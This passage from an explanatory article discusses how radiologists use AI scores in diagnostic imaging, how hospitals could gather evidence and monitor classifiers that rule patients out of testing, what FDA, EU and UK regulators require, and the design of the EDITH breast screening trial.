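| Rated below 4, among breasts that the experts rated below 4 | about 94% | about 94% |

The residents' confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57, while their exact agreement with the experts barely changed. In 325 readings, they changed only their confidence. They attributed 271 of these changes to trust in the AI and 18 to an overlooked finding. Feeling surer when a second source agrees is reasonable only to the extent that the source is accurate and adds new information.

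The gain at category 4 matters more to patients because a biopsy usually follows a reading at that level. Residents raised 63 readings to category 4 or above and lowered 33 below it. Their readings were compared with the experts' opinions, not with biopsy results, so the gain doesn't show that the residents would have found more cancers.

The study had no control arm in which residents re-read the images without AI. A second look, four more weeks of training and seeing their first answers could explain some of the changes. The AI probably had some influence, since residents raised 63 categories and lowered 3 when it reported high suspicion, and raised 12 and lowered 67 when it reported no findings. The second look could also explain part of this pattern, because a breast that the AI flags may look suspicious to a careful reader anyway.

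Residents changed their category or confidence in 77% of the readings where their initial confidence was lowest, but in only 5% of those where it was highest. Advice may therefore do little about confident mistakes like those in the bone X-ray study. An older experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy among trained radiologists. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that explained AI advice on chest X-rays made them more confident, but their slight improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant. Internal medicine and emergency doctors did become significantly more accurate.

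### Percentages, categories, track records and consequences

A percentage gives the doctor the number that the threshold formulas use. She still has to combine it with what she already knows and compare it with the right threshold. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, even professional radiologists had trouble combining the percentage with their own knowledge.

A category is easier to read than a percentage but, like a leading label, can hide differences that change what the clinician should do. In the lung infection example, categories with boundaries at 1.3% and 59% would avoid this problem, but a manufacturer can't set those boundaries without knowing which test and treatment the hospital uses.

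Categories can also indicate how far to trust the score. Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues presented such a display for mammograms at the 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. It marks each case as a reliable positive, a reliable negative or uncertain, and uncertain cases come with advice that radiologists rely on their own assessment. The table gives the results from Hall (2026), *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*.

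| | No AI | Standard AI | AI with reliability zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% in the text, 93% in the summary |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Without AI, a third of the examinations that readers called negative came from women with cancer. In ordinary screening the figure is a few per thousand, so the test set must have contained a very high share of cancers. Specificity, positive predictive value and AUC did not differ significantly. A gain of more than 30 percentage points in sensitivity at the same specificity should raise the AUC noticeably, so the study was probably too small to measure these differences well. Bahl says larger reader studies are needed.

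Pesapane's study tested heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most affected the AI's output. When wrong advice came first, the radiologists followed it in 17.8% of cases with a heatmap, half as often as without one. But they always read with heatmaps last, after seeing the same examinations twice, so familiarity may have helped. The researchers had also altered the recommendations, apparently without altering the heatmaps to match, and a mismatch could have warned the radiologists. When a network makes a mistake of its own, the heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and may make the mistake look more convincing.

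Another option is to show how often the system was right on similar past cases. For example, a doctor might see that the system got 26 of the 40 most similar cases right, even though it is right 90% of the time overall. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 272 people that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve participants' decisions, but showing its record on similar cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. Participants did not report understanding the AI any better, so asking users whether a display helps them is a poor way to test it.

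The abstract describes these 272 people only as "participants", not physicians, so the result may not apply to doctors. The other experiments in this section recruited radiologists, residents or other medical professionals, apart from the studies by Song and Bahl, whose participants are identified only as "readers" in news reports. A program's record on similar cases is also useful only if there are enough of them. For a rare tumour there may be only three, and a program that got two right could be either excellent or poor.

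A display could instead state what each action is likely to cost. Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, tried this for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that wearable sensors can detect. The data were pulse recordings, not images. If correct results cost nothing and $p$ is the probability of the condition, then, apart from the fixed cost of screening,

$$\text{cost of acting} = (1-p)\,C_{FP}, \qquad \text{cost of not acting} = p\,C_{FN},$$

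where $C_{FP}$ is the cost of a false positive and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative. The two are equal at $p = C_{FP}/(C_{FP}+C_{FN})$, which has the same form as the formula for treating without a further test. In Bench's three scenarios, this break-even probability fell from 38% to 22% as the assumed yearly risk of stroke after a missed diagnosis rose from 2.5% to 5.5%.

In the lung infection example, a display of this sort would replace "5% risk" with a statement that, compared with waiting, testing saves about 7 lives per 1,000 such patients and treating at once loses 9. The doctor would not need to know the thresholds, but she would have to trust the assumed harms and benefits. An error in them would be harder to notice than when they are kept separate from the probability.

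Bench used the expected costs to decide which predictions to accept. When false negatives cost much more than false positives and the system kept most of its predictions, this generally led to lower actual costs than accepting the most confident predictions. The advantage varied with noise in the recordings, and noise also made the probabilities less reliable. Bench calls the cost model a toy, tested no human readers and does not claim that clinicians would understand costs better than percentages.

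### Better answers and better test ordering

None of these experiments counted the tests that doctors ordered for real patients. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, notes that most studies test algorithms alone rather than with radiologists. MASAI followed real patients, and its radiologists saw the AI's scores. But it can't show what a calibrated probability would add, because the scores were ranks from 1 to 10 and the trial also changed how many radiologists read each mammogram.

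A display that improves results in a reader study can lead to many more needless tests in practice, because reader studies usually include a much higher proportion of patients with disease. Suppose a new display raises sensitivity from 80% to 90% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 7%. In a study with 100 cancers and 100 normal mammograms, readers would find 10 more cancers and raise 2 more false alarms. Among 10,000 women in a screening programme, 70 of whom have cancer, they would find 7 more cancers and raise about 199 more false alarms. By the net benefit formula, this is an improvement only if the programme's decision threshold is below about 3.4%.

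Accurate probabilities may reduce needless testing. In an older survey, health practitioners put the chance of breast cancer after a negative mammogram at 5%, when the actual chance is below 0.05%. They put the chance of reduced blood flow to the heart after a positive stress test at 70%, when it is between 2% and 11%. The researchers said such overestimates probably contribute to overuse of medical care, according to AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*.

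But doctors may not act on the probabilities they state. A 5% chance of cancer is more than twice the limit for a "probably benign" finding, so doctors who believed and acted on this figure would send every woman with a normal mammogram for more tests. They don't, so they must base their orders on something else, perhaps the radiologist's category or a guideline. Correcting the figure might then change what doctors tell patients but not which tests they order.

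## What evidence would justify relying on the score

A doctor who orders the tests can overrule a displayed score. If a program decides which patients go without a test, its mistakes may go unnoticed until those patients come back ill. A hospital that wants a classifier to make this decision needs evidence about that particular use. Safety engineers set out such evidence as an assurance case, which consists of one claim about safety in a stated setting, the smaller claims it depends on, and, for each of these, a measurement that could prove it wrong.

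In the lung infection example, testing is better than waiting once the probability of infection exceeds 1.3%. Suppose a hospital plans to skip the lung test when the classifier gives a patient a probability below 0.5%. The main claim, supported by five smaller ones, is that these patients are better off without the test. It covers adults who come to this hospital with a cough, have an X-ray on one of its current scanners and get a score from version 4 of the classifier.

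| Claim | Measurement | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients below the cut-off have a low enough risk | Follow all of them up and count infections | The infection rate could be 1.3% or more |
| The cut-off suits every scanner and software version | Repeat the count for each one | One scanner or version fails |
| Few patients cross the cut-off when someone repeats the X-ray | Score pairs of X-rays taken close together | More than 2% of patients cross it |
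| Bad images do limited harm | Blur, compress and brighten X-rays of infected patients | More than 5% of them drop below the cut-off |
| Clinicians can handle the cases the program refuses | Run the program alongside normal care for some weeks | Clinicians fall behind, or miss too many infections among these cases |

The 2% and 5% limits are invented. A hospital should set its own limits based on the harms involved, and do so before it sees any results. For instance, when a score crosses the cut-off, it does more harm the further the patient's true risk is above 1.3%.

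Repeat X-rays are difficult to obtain because each one exposes the patient to radiation. The hospital could use X-rays that staff had to repeat anyway, although the first image is often poor. The pixel certificates described earlier are little help with poor images because they cover only changes smaller than an ordinary difference in exposure. The hospital can also limit the harm without changing the classifier, for example by testing every patient with low blood oxygen regardless of the score.

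### How many patients the claims need

If the true infection rate among ruled-out patients is $p$, the chance of finding no infections in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Finding no infections in about 230 ruled-out patients shows that the infection rate among such patients is below 1.3%. If the lung test carried no risk, the test threshold would be 0.2%, and the hospital would need about 1,500 ruled-out patients with no infections to show that the rate is below it. Each infection the hospital finds increases the number of patients it needs.

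| Infections among ruled-out patients | Patients needed to show a rate under 1.3% | Patients needed to show a rate under 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 365 | 2,370 |
| 2 | 485 | 3,150 |
| 3 | 595 | 3,880 |

A hospital that plans for only 230 patients will probably reject a good classifier, because the classifier passes only if none of them has an infection. If the true infection rate is 0.5%, the chance of that is 32%. With 1,000 patients, the hospital can accept up to six infections, and the same classifier passes about three quarters of the time.

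The cut-off also needs a safety margin. Suppose the hospital ruled out everyone below 1.3% and wanted to check the patients just under that line, whose true risk is 1.2%. It would need about 32,000 such patients to have even a 50% chance of showing that their risk is below 1.3%. A cut-off of 0.5% avoids this problem, but it means testing some patients who would do slightly better without the test.

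A low rate of disease among ruled-out patients is also weak evidence when the disease is rare. At the London screening sites, cancer was found in 7.9 women per 1,000, so a program that ruled women out at random would have a cancer rate of 0.79% among those it ruled out, well under a 1.3% limit. The hospital should therefore also count how many patients with the disease the program rules out. If it rules out none of 59, the true share of patients with the disease that it rules out is below 5%, by the same arithmetic as for accepted answers in selective prediction. Finding 59 infected patients takes about 1,200 X-rays at a prevalence of 5%, and finding 59 cancers takes about 7,500 mammograms at the London rate.

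All these figures assume the hospital learns what happened to every patient. If it loses track of 5 of the 230 and finds no infections in the rest, the upper bound would be about 4.5% instead of 1.3% if all five were infected. The hospital must also count patients rather than X-rays, because three X-rays of one person provide less information than one X-ray each of three people.

### New scanners, new versions and small groups

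Suppose none of 1,500 ruled-out patients has an infection, but only 150 of them were X-rayed on the hospital's newest scanner. The upper bound on the infection rate is 0.2% for the whole group but 2% for the new scanner's patients, and 2% is above the threshold. The hospital has found no problem with the new scanner, but it hasn't shown that the program is safe to use with it. Checking every combination of two scanners, two software versions and two patient groups would require 1,840 ruled-out patients, 230 for each of the eight combinations.

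Separate samples are unnecessary where there is good reason to expect the same result, for instance on two identical scanners with the same settings. Assuming this too readily is risky. In the Scottish recall case, an ordinary software upgrade to the mammography machines was enough to change the scores. The University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?* reports that once the researchers knew how the program, Mia, behaved on local equipment, they ran a prospective study called GEMINI. With Mia's help, radiologists found 11 additional cancers, an increase of 10.4%. The main way of using Mia that the study evaluated would also have cut the reading workload by up to 31%.

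A hospital can check a new version of the classifier more easily than a new scanner, because it can run the new version on stored X-rays whose outcomes it already knows. It has no stored images from a newly installed scanner, so it has to collect them and wait for follow-up.

The UK breast screening programme already has a suitable collection. Its quality assurance scheme, PERFORMS, regularly gives human readers sets of difficult mammograms with known diagnoses. Researchers ran two successive versions of Lunit's mammography program on ten of these sets, 600 cases in all. The old version had an AUC of 0.93 and a specificity of 87.4%, and the new one had an AUC of 0.94 and a specificity of 88.2%. The versions did not differ significantly in AUC or sensitivity.

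Such a check is fast enough to repeat with every update and would reveal a badly broken one. It is worse at detecting small drops in performance, because finding no significant difference in 600 cases doesn't prove that two versions are equivalent. The sets also contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so they can't be used to estimate how many healthy women a programme would recall. Human readers took these tests between 2012 and 2023, so the results are weak evidence of performance on newer scanners.

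### What regulators ask for

The FDA covers many of these measurements in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The agency recommends test images from different sites than the training images, and suggests at least three geographically diverse US sites. It also asks for results broken down by patient group, site and equipment. It recommends that manufacturers set their pass criteria in advance and compare them with a confidence limit, because an estimate alone doesn't account for chance. It also asks them to report any difference between the version they tested and the version they release.

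Under one recommendation, results for a group of patients need statistical power only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that group. This leaves a large gap, because a manufacturer could report no missed infections among 40 ruled-out patients with weakened immune systems, a result compatible with a true rate of 7%.

In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain any calibration of the output. For risk scores, it suggests methods including calibration plots and decision curves. To assess stability, it asks for repeated measurements of the same patient "when feasible, and appropriate", and accepts that radiation may rule them out.

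The FDA guidance has no separate test for abstention, but it warns about programs that discard poor images. Some of those images may be difficult cases, so a program that discards more of them can look more accurate. The FDA recommends a worst-case calculation that counts every discarded case as an error. Suppose a program discards the X-rays of 20 out of 120 infected patients and detects 97 of the other 100. Its sensitivity is 97% without the discarded cases and 81% in the worst case. If doctors review the discarded cases, the share of infections detected may be much higher than 81%, but the doctors' detections don't count toward the program's sensitivity.

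The draft's recommendations are not binding. The FDA put the final version of this guidance on its B-list, and it publishes documents on that list only as resources permit, according to *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*.

A separate FDA guidance covers updates made under predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes, the tests each must pass and the risks involved. The FDA first issued it in December 2024 and issued a final text on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that once the FDA has authorised a product with such a plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each. How well this protects patients depends on the tests in the plan. If the plan requires only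 that the AUC doesn't fall, an update that halves every reported probability would pass.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation now applies to diagnostic software. Annex I requires diagnostic devices to have "sufficient accuracy, precision and stability" for their purpose, and software to be repeatable and reliable. Manufacturers must also monitor their products after sale. These duties are general, and the regulation does not specify a test for a classifier's probabilities.

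Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to perform consistently throughout their life and to resist errors and attacks, including adversarial examples. Manufacturers must also declare accuracy figures in the instructions. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stop it. These duties will not apply to AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, under an amendment reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

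In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies 2002 regulations whose requirements for repeatable and reliable software come from an older EU directive. Stricter duties to monitor devices after sale took effect in June 2025, and that September the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. MHRA approval doesn't put a product into a screening programme. The University of Glasgow notes that the UK National Screening Committee did not recommend AI for breast screening because the evidence was too weak and too scarce.

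| Document | Status | Calibration | Stability | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft of January 2025, not binding | Explain it; plots suggested for risk scores | Repeat measurements where feasible | Worst-case analysis of discarded images |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Final since August 2025; plans are optional | Depends on the plan | Depends on the plan | Depends on the plan |
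| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Not specified | General duty | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to regulated products from August 2028 | Not specified | General duty | Not specified |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | In force | Not specified | General duty | Not specified |

None of these texts explicitly requires a manufacturer to show that reported probabilities match observed frequencies, that retrained versions agree about the same patients, or that clinicians do better on the cases a program refuses. A manufacturer that advertises a probability must still support that claim under the general performance rules. But a hospital can't infer from an authorisation that anyone has measured calibration around 1.3%, so it should ask for the figures or measure calibration itself.

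Rules for multimodal models are at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the paper lists as one risk that devices may perform worse in real-world use than in test environments, and it proposes grading devices partly by how independently they act.

### Monitoring after deployment

Scanners, patients and software change after a hospital finishes its checks. The FDA points out that users may be slow to notice a decline in performance when a process is highly automated, or when the doctor who sees the result is not the one who later learns the diagnosis. Both conditions apply to a program that rules patients out.

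The fastest signal is the distribution of the scores, particularly the share of patients below the cut-off. Suppose a hospital takes 500 of these X-rays a week and the program normally rules out 40% of the patients. The weekly share would fall outside the range of about 33% to 47% by chance in only one week in 370, so the hospital could set an alarm at those limits. If a scanner update raised the average share to 48%, the alarm would have about a three in four chance of going off in the first week.

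The hospital needs such a chart for each scanner. If it has four equally busy scanners and only one gets the update, the overall share rises from 40% to 42%, which is well within the limits. A single scanner takes only 125 X-rays a week, so its limits must be wider, and the alarm may take several weeks to go off. Screening programmes can chart recall rates in the same way.

Such an alarm shows that something has changed, but the cause could be a scanner, a holiday week or a real fall in infections. The FDA's suggested monitoring plan therefore also covers changes in prevalence and patient characteristics, corrupted or missing data, and changes in how staff use the program. A classifier can also get worse while the share of patients it rules out stays the same, if it starts ruling out different patients.

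Only outcomes can reveal whether the program has started to miss more infections. If it rules out 200 patients a week and 0.3% of them are infected, the hospital should expect two or three missed infections every four weeks. It could set an alarm to go off at eight, which would happen by chance in about one four-week period in 300. If the rate rose to 1.5%, the alarm would go off within four weeks about nine times in ten, after the program had ruled out about 12 infected patients. For cancers that take three years to appear, this alarm would come years too late, so a screening programme has to rely more on score distributions and stored test sets.

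The hospital must also keep checking whether the patients it doesn't test are infected. Giving the lung test to a random sample of them would be the most reliable way to find out, but at a 0.5% probability of infection, the test's risk outweighs its benefit. A phone call two weeks later is safer but may miss mild infections.

Somebody needs the authority to switch the program off and a rule for when to do it. The hospital also needs enough capacity to manage without it. If the program rules out 40% of patients, switching it off raises the number of lung tests by two thirds at once. A hospital that has given up those test slots may hesitate to act on an alarm, so it should agree beforehand on a fallback, such as using a much lower cut-off until it finds the cause of the alarm.

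### The EDITH trial

EDITH, a UK trial of AI in breast screening, is large enough to answer some of these questions. Recruitment has begun at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of about 30 centres, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (23 November 2026). The trial register had given May as the expected date for the first participants.

According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial will include 660,000 women. It randomly assigns whole clinic days to one of three arms:

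| Arm | How staff read the mammograms |
|---|---|
| Control | Two human readers, without AI |
| AI as second reader | One human reader, then AI looks for cancers that the reader may have missed |
| AI first | One human reader if the AI score is low and two if it is high; the readers see the AI result |

In both AI arms, disagreements about recalling a woman go to a third expert or a panel. In the AI-first arm, all mammograms with a very high score also go to a third expert or a panel. Each centre uses one AI program, chosen at random, in both of its AI arms.

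The first analysis will compare cancer detection and recalls. The investigators consider one additional cancer per 1,000 women a meaningful gain, based on the difference in MASAI, and will accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, cites 2.1 million women screened in the UK each year, so these rates would mean about 2,100 more cancers found and 4,200 more recalls a year. Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of the trial's leaders, told the press that the researchers want to avoid needless recalls and the diagnosis of mild disease that would never have caused symptoms. Because some of the additional cancers could be of this kind, a higher detection rate would not be enough to show that women benefit.

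EDITH also includes several of the checks in an assurance case. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes a short set-up phase in which two experts read every mammogram as usual while the AI runs alongside, so the centre can check that it works as expected. The investigators will record how often the AI fails to read an examination, for example because of breast implants. Women whose examinations it can't read get two human readers but still count in their assigned arm, so the results will cover the whole pathway. Towards the end, a separate study will run the competing programs on stored mammograms from the trial to see which works best with each make of machine. The investigators also aim to develop a method for monitoring AI across the country.

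The trial will provide more information about the pathways than about any one product. With 220,000 women per arm and about 8 cancers per 1,000, the estimated difference in detection between two arms should be accurate to within about 0.5 per 1,000, ignoring the grouping by clinic day. The New Statesman reports that four companies are taking part. If each supplies a quarter of the centres, the estimate for a single program would be accurate only to within about 1 per 1,000, which is as large as the gain the investigators are looking for.

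At least one human expert will read every mammogram in EDITH, so the trial can't show whether a program could safely rule out cancer without a human reader. Results on missed cancers will also take time, because enrolment is due to end in November 2028 and the final analysis requires either a second screening round or more than three years of follow-up. Results on interval cancers for all the women are therefore unlikely before the end of 2031.

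### Is a good trial enough?

Most technical checks are arguably unnecessary once a trial has shown good outcomes. Calibration and flip rates matter to patients only because they affect whether cancers are found and harm is avoided. A trial measures these outcomes directly, and it includes effects that software tests cannot detect, such as radiologists becoming careless. A classifier could also pass every technical test and still do no good, as in LungIMPACT, where faster X-ray reports did not significantly speed up diagnosis.

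This argument is convincing for the product, setting and patients in the trial. It is weaker for harms that the trial was too small to detect. Even with more than 105,000 women, MASAI could not exclude a 15% increase in interval cancers, and a problem affecting only one make of scanner could be hidden in its average results. A trial also can't show whether a later software update has changed the scores at a particular hospital.

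The opposite argument is that a trial of one version can't justify relying on the next. By the time EDITH's results on interval cancers are available, its suppliers may have replaced their programs several times. An update can matter, as when a newer version of Transpara changed which cancers got the top score. On a strict view, every update would need a new trial, and no trial would finish in time to be useful.

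A trial of an older version can still be useful after a software update, because much of what it measures concerns people and procedures, such as how one radiologist reads with AI support, how often a panel overrules a recall and how many women come back for more tests. These findings should still apply if the new version gives nearly all women the same result as the old one, which a programme can check on stored mammograms before it installs the update. If the new version sends many more women down the single-reader route, or if radiologists see a different kind of display, the old trial is a poor guide and the programme needs new evidence from real readings. The FDA's draft usefully recommends that investigators record which version of the software each patient in a study received, so that a later analysis can compare results before and after an update.
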